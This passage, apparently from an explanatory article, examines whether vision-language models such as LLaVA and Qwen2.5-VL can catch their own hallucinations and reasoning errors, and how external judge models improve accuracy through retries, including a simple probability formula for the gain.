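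This test can't show whether self-checking makes captions more accurate overall, because the experimenters asked only about objects they knew to be absent. A model that answered "no" to every question would have scored perfectly. The figures also imply that LLaVA rejected just under 40% of the objects it had hallucinated and confirmed the rest. It has an F1 score of 85.9% on POPE, a separate test of whether objects are present, so it doesn't simply answer "no" every time. But it seems much less reliable about objects it has already hallucinated.

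### Looking up a fact and working out an answer

The two studies involve different kinds of checking. A model can check whether a photograph contains a clock by looking at the image. While writing a caption, it may mention a clock because similar rooms often have one and the sentence so far suggests it. Asking the model directly, "Is there a clock?", makes the check easier because it removes much of that influence.

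A geometry answer usually has to be calculated, so a judge can't look it up. To choose among eight solutions, the model has to read the diagram, follow each argument and compare results. If it misread an angle when solving the problem, it will probably misread it again as a judge, and every solution based on the wrong angle will look sound. The small models in these tests were not reliably better at checking written steps than at finding them, although checking should still be easier in theory.

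If this explanation is right, self-checking should help with geometry when the model checks one visual fact at a time, such as whether a marked angle is 40°, and then checks the calculation separately. *Grounding the Score* divides the work in a similar way but uses a separately trained model to read the image.

A judge can also help by making the policy try again. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Rethink*, had Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters answer questions about photographs, science and tables. A separate InternVL3 model accepted or rejected each answer, and the Qwen model answered again after a rejection. This improved accuracy, generally more so with larger judges (up to 38 billion parameters).

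Suppose the policy is right with probability p on each attempt, independently, and gets one retry. If the judge accepts right answers with probability a and rejects wrong ones with probability b, the gain in accuracy is

p(1 − p)(a + b − 1)

With p = 0.5, a judge that accepts 90% of right answers (a = 0.9) and rejects 40% of wrong ones (b = 0.4) raises accuracy by 7.5 points. A judge that accepts everything (a = 1, b = 0) adds nothing, and InternVL2.5-8B behaves roughly this way when prompted to judge itself. In practice, a retry isn't independent, because a rejection also prompts the policy to avoid its previous answer.

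When Zhu and colleagues had the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model judge its own answers, accuracy varied with the wording of the prompt. Across eight prompts, it ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% on photographs and from 51.4% to 57.0% on tables. Accuracy fell steadily as the model was made to write and answer more checking questions of its own. Each extra question gives the model another chance to misread the image, so longer self-checking can add errors as well as catch them.

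The benefit from larger external judges fits the same account, since a stronger model is less likely to repeat the policy's mistakes. But it is also more likely to answer the question correctly on its own. Pairing a 38-billion-parameter judge with a small policy would show that judging is easier than answering only if the pair outperformed the judge answering the questions alone.
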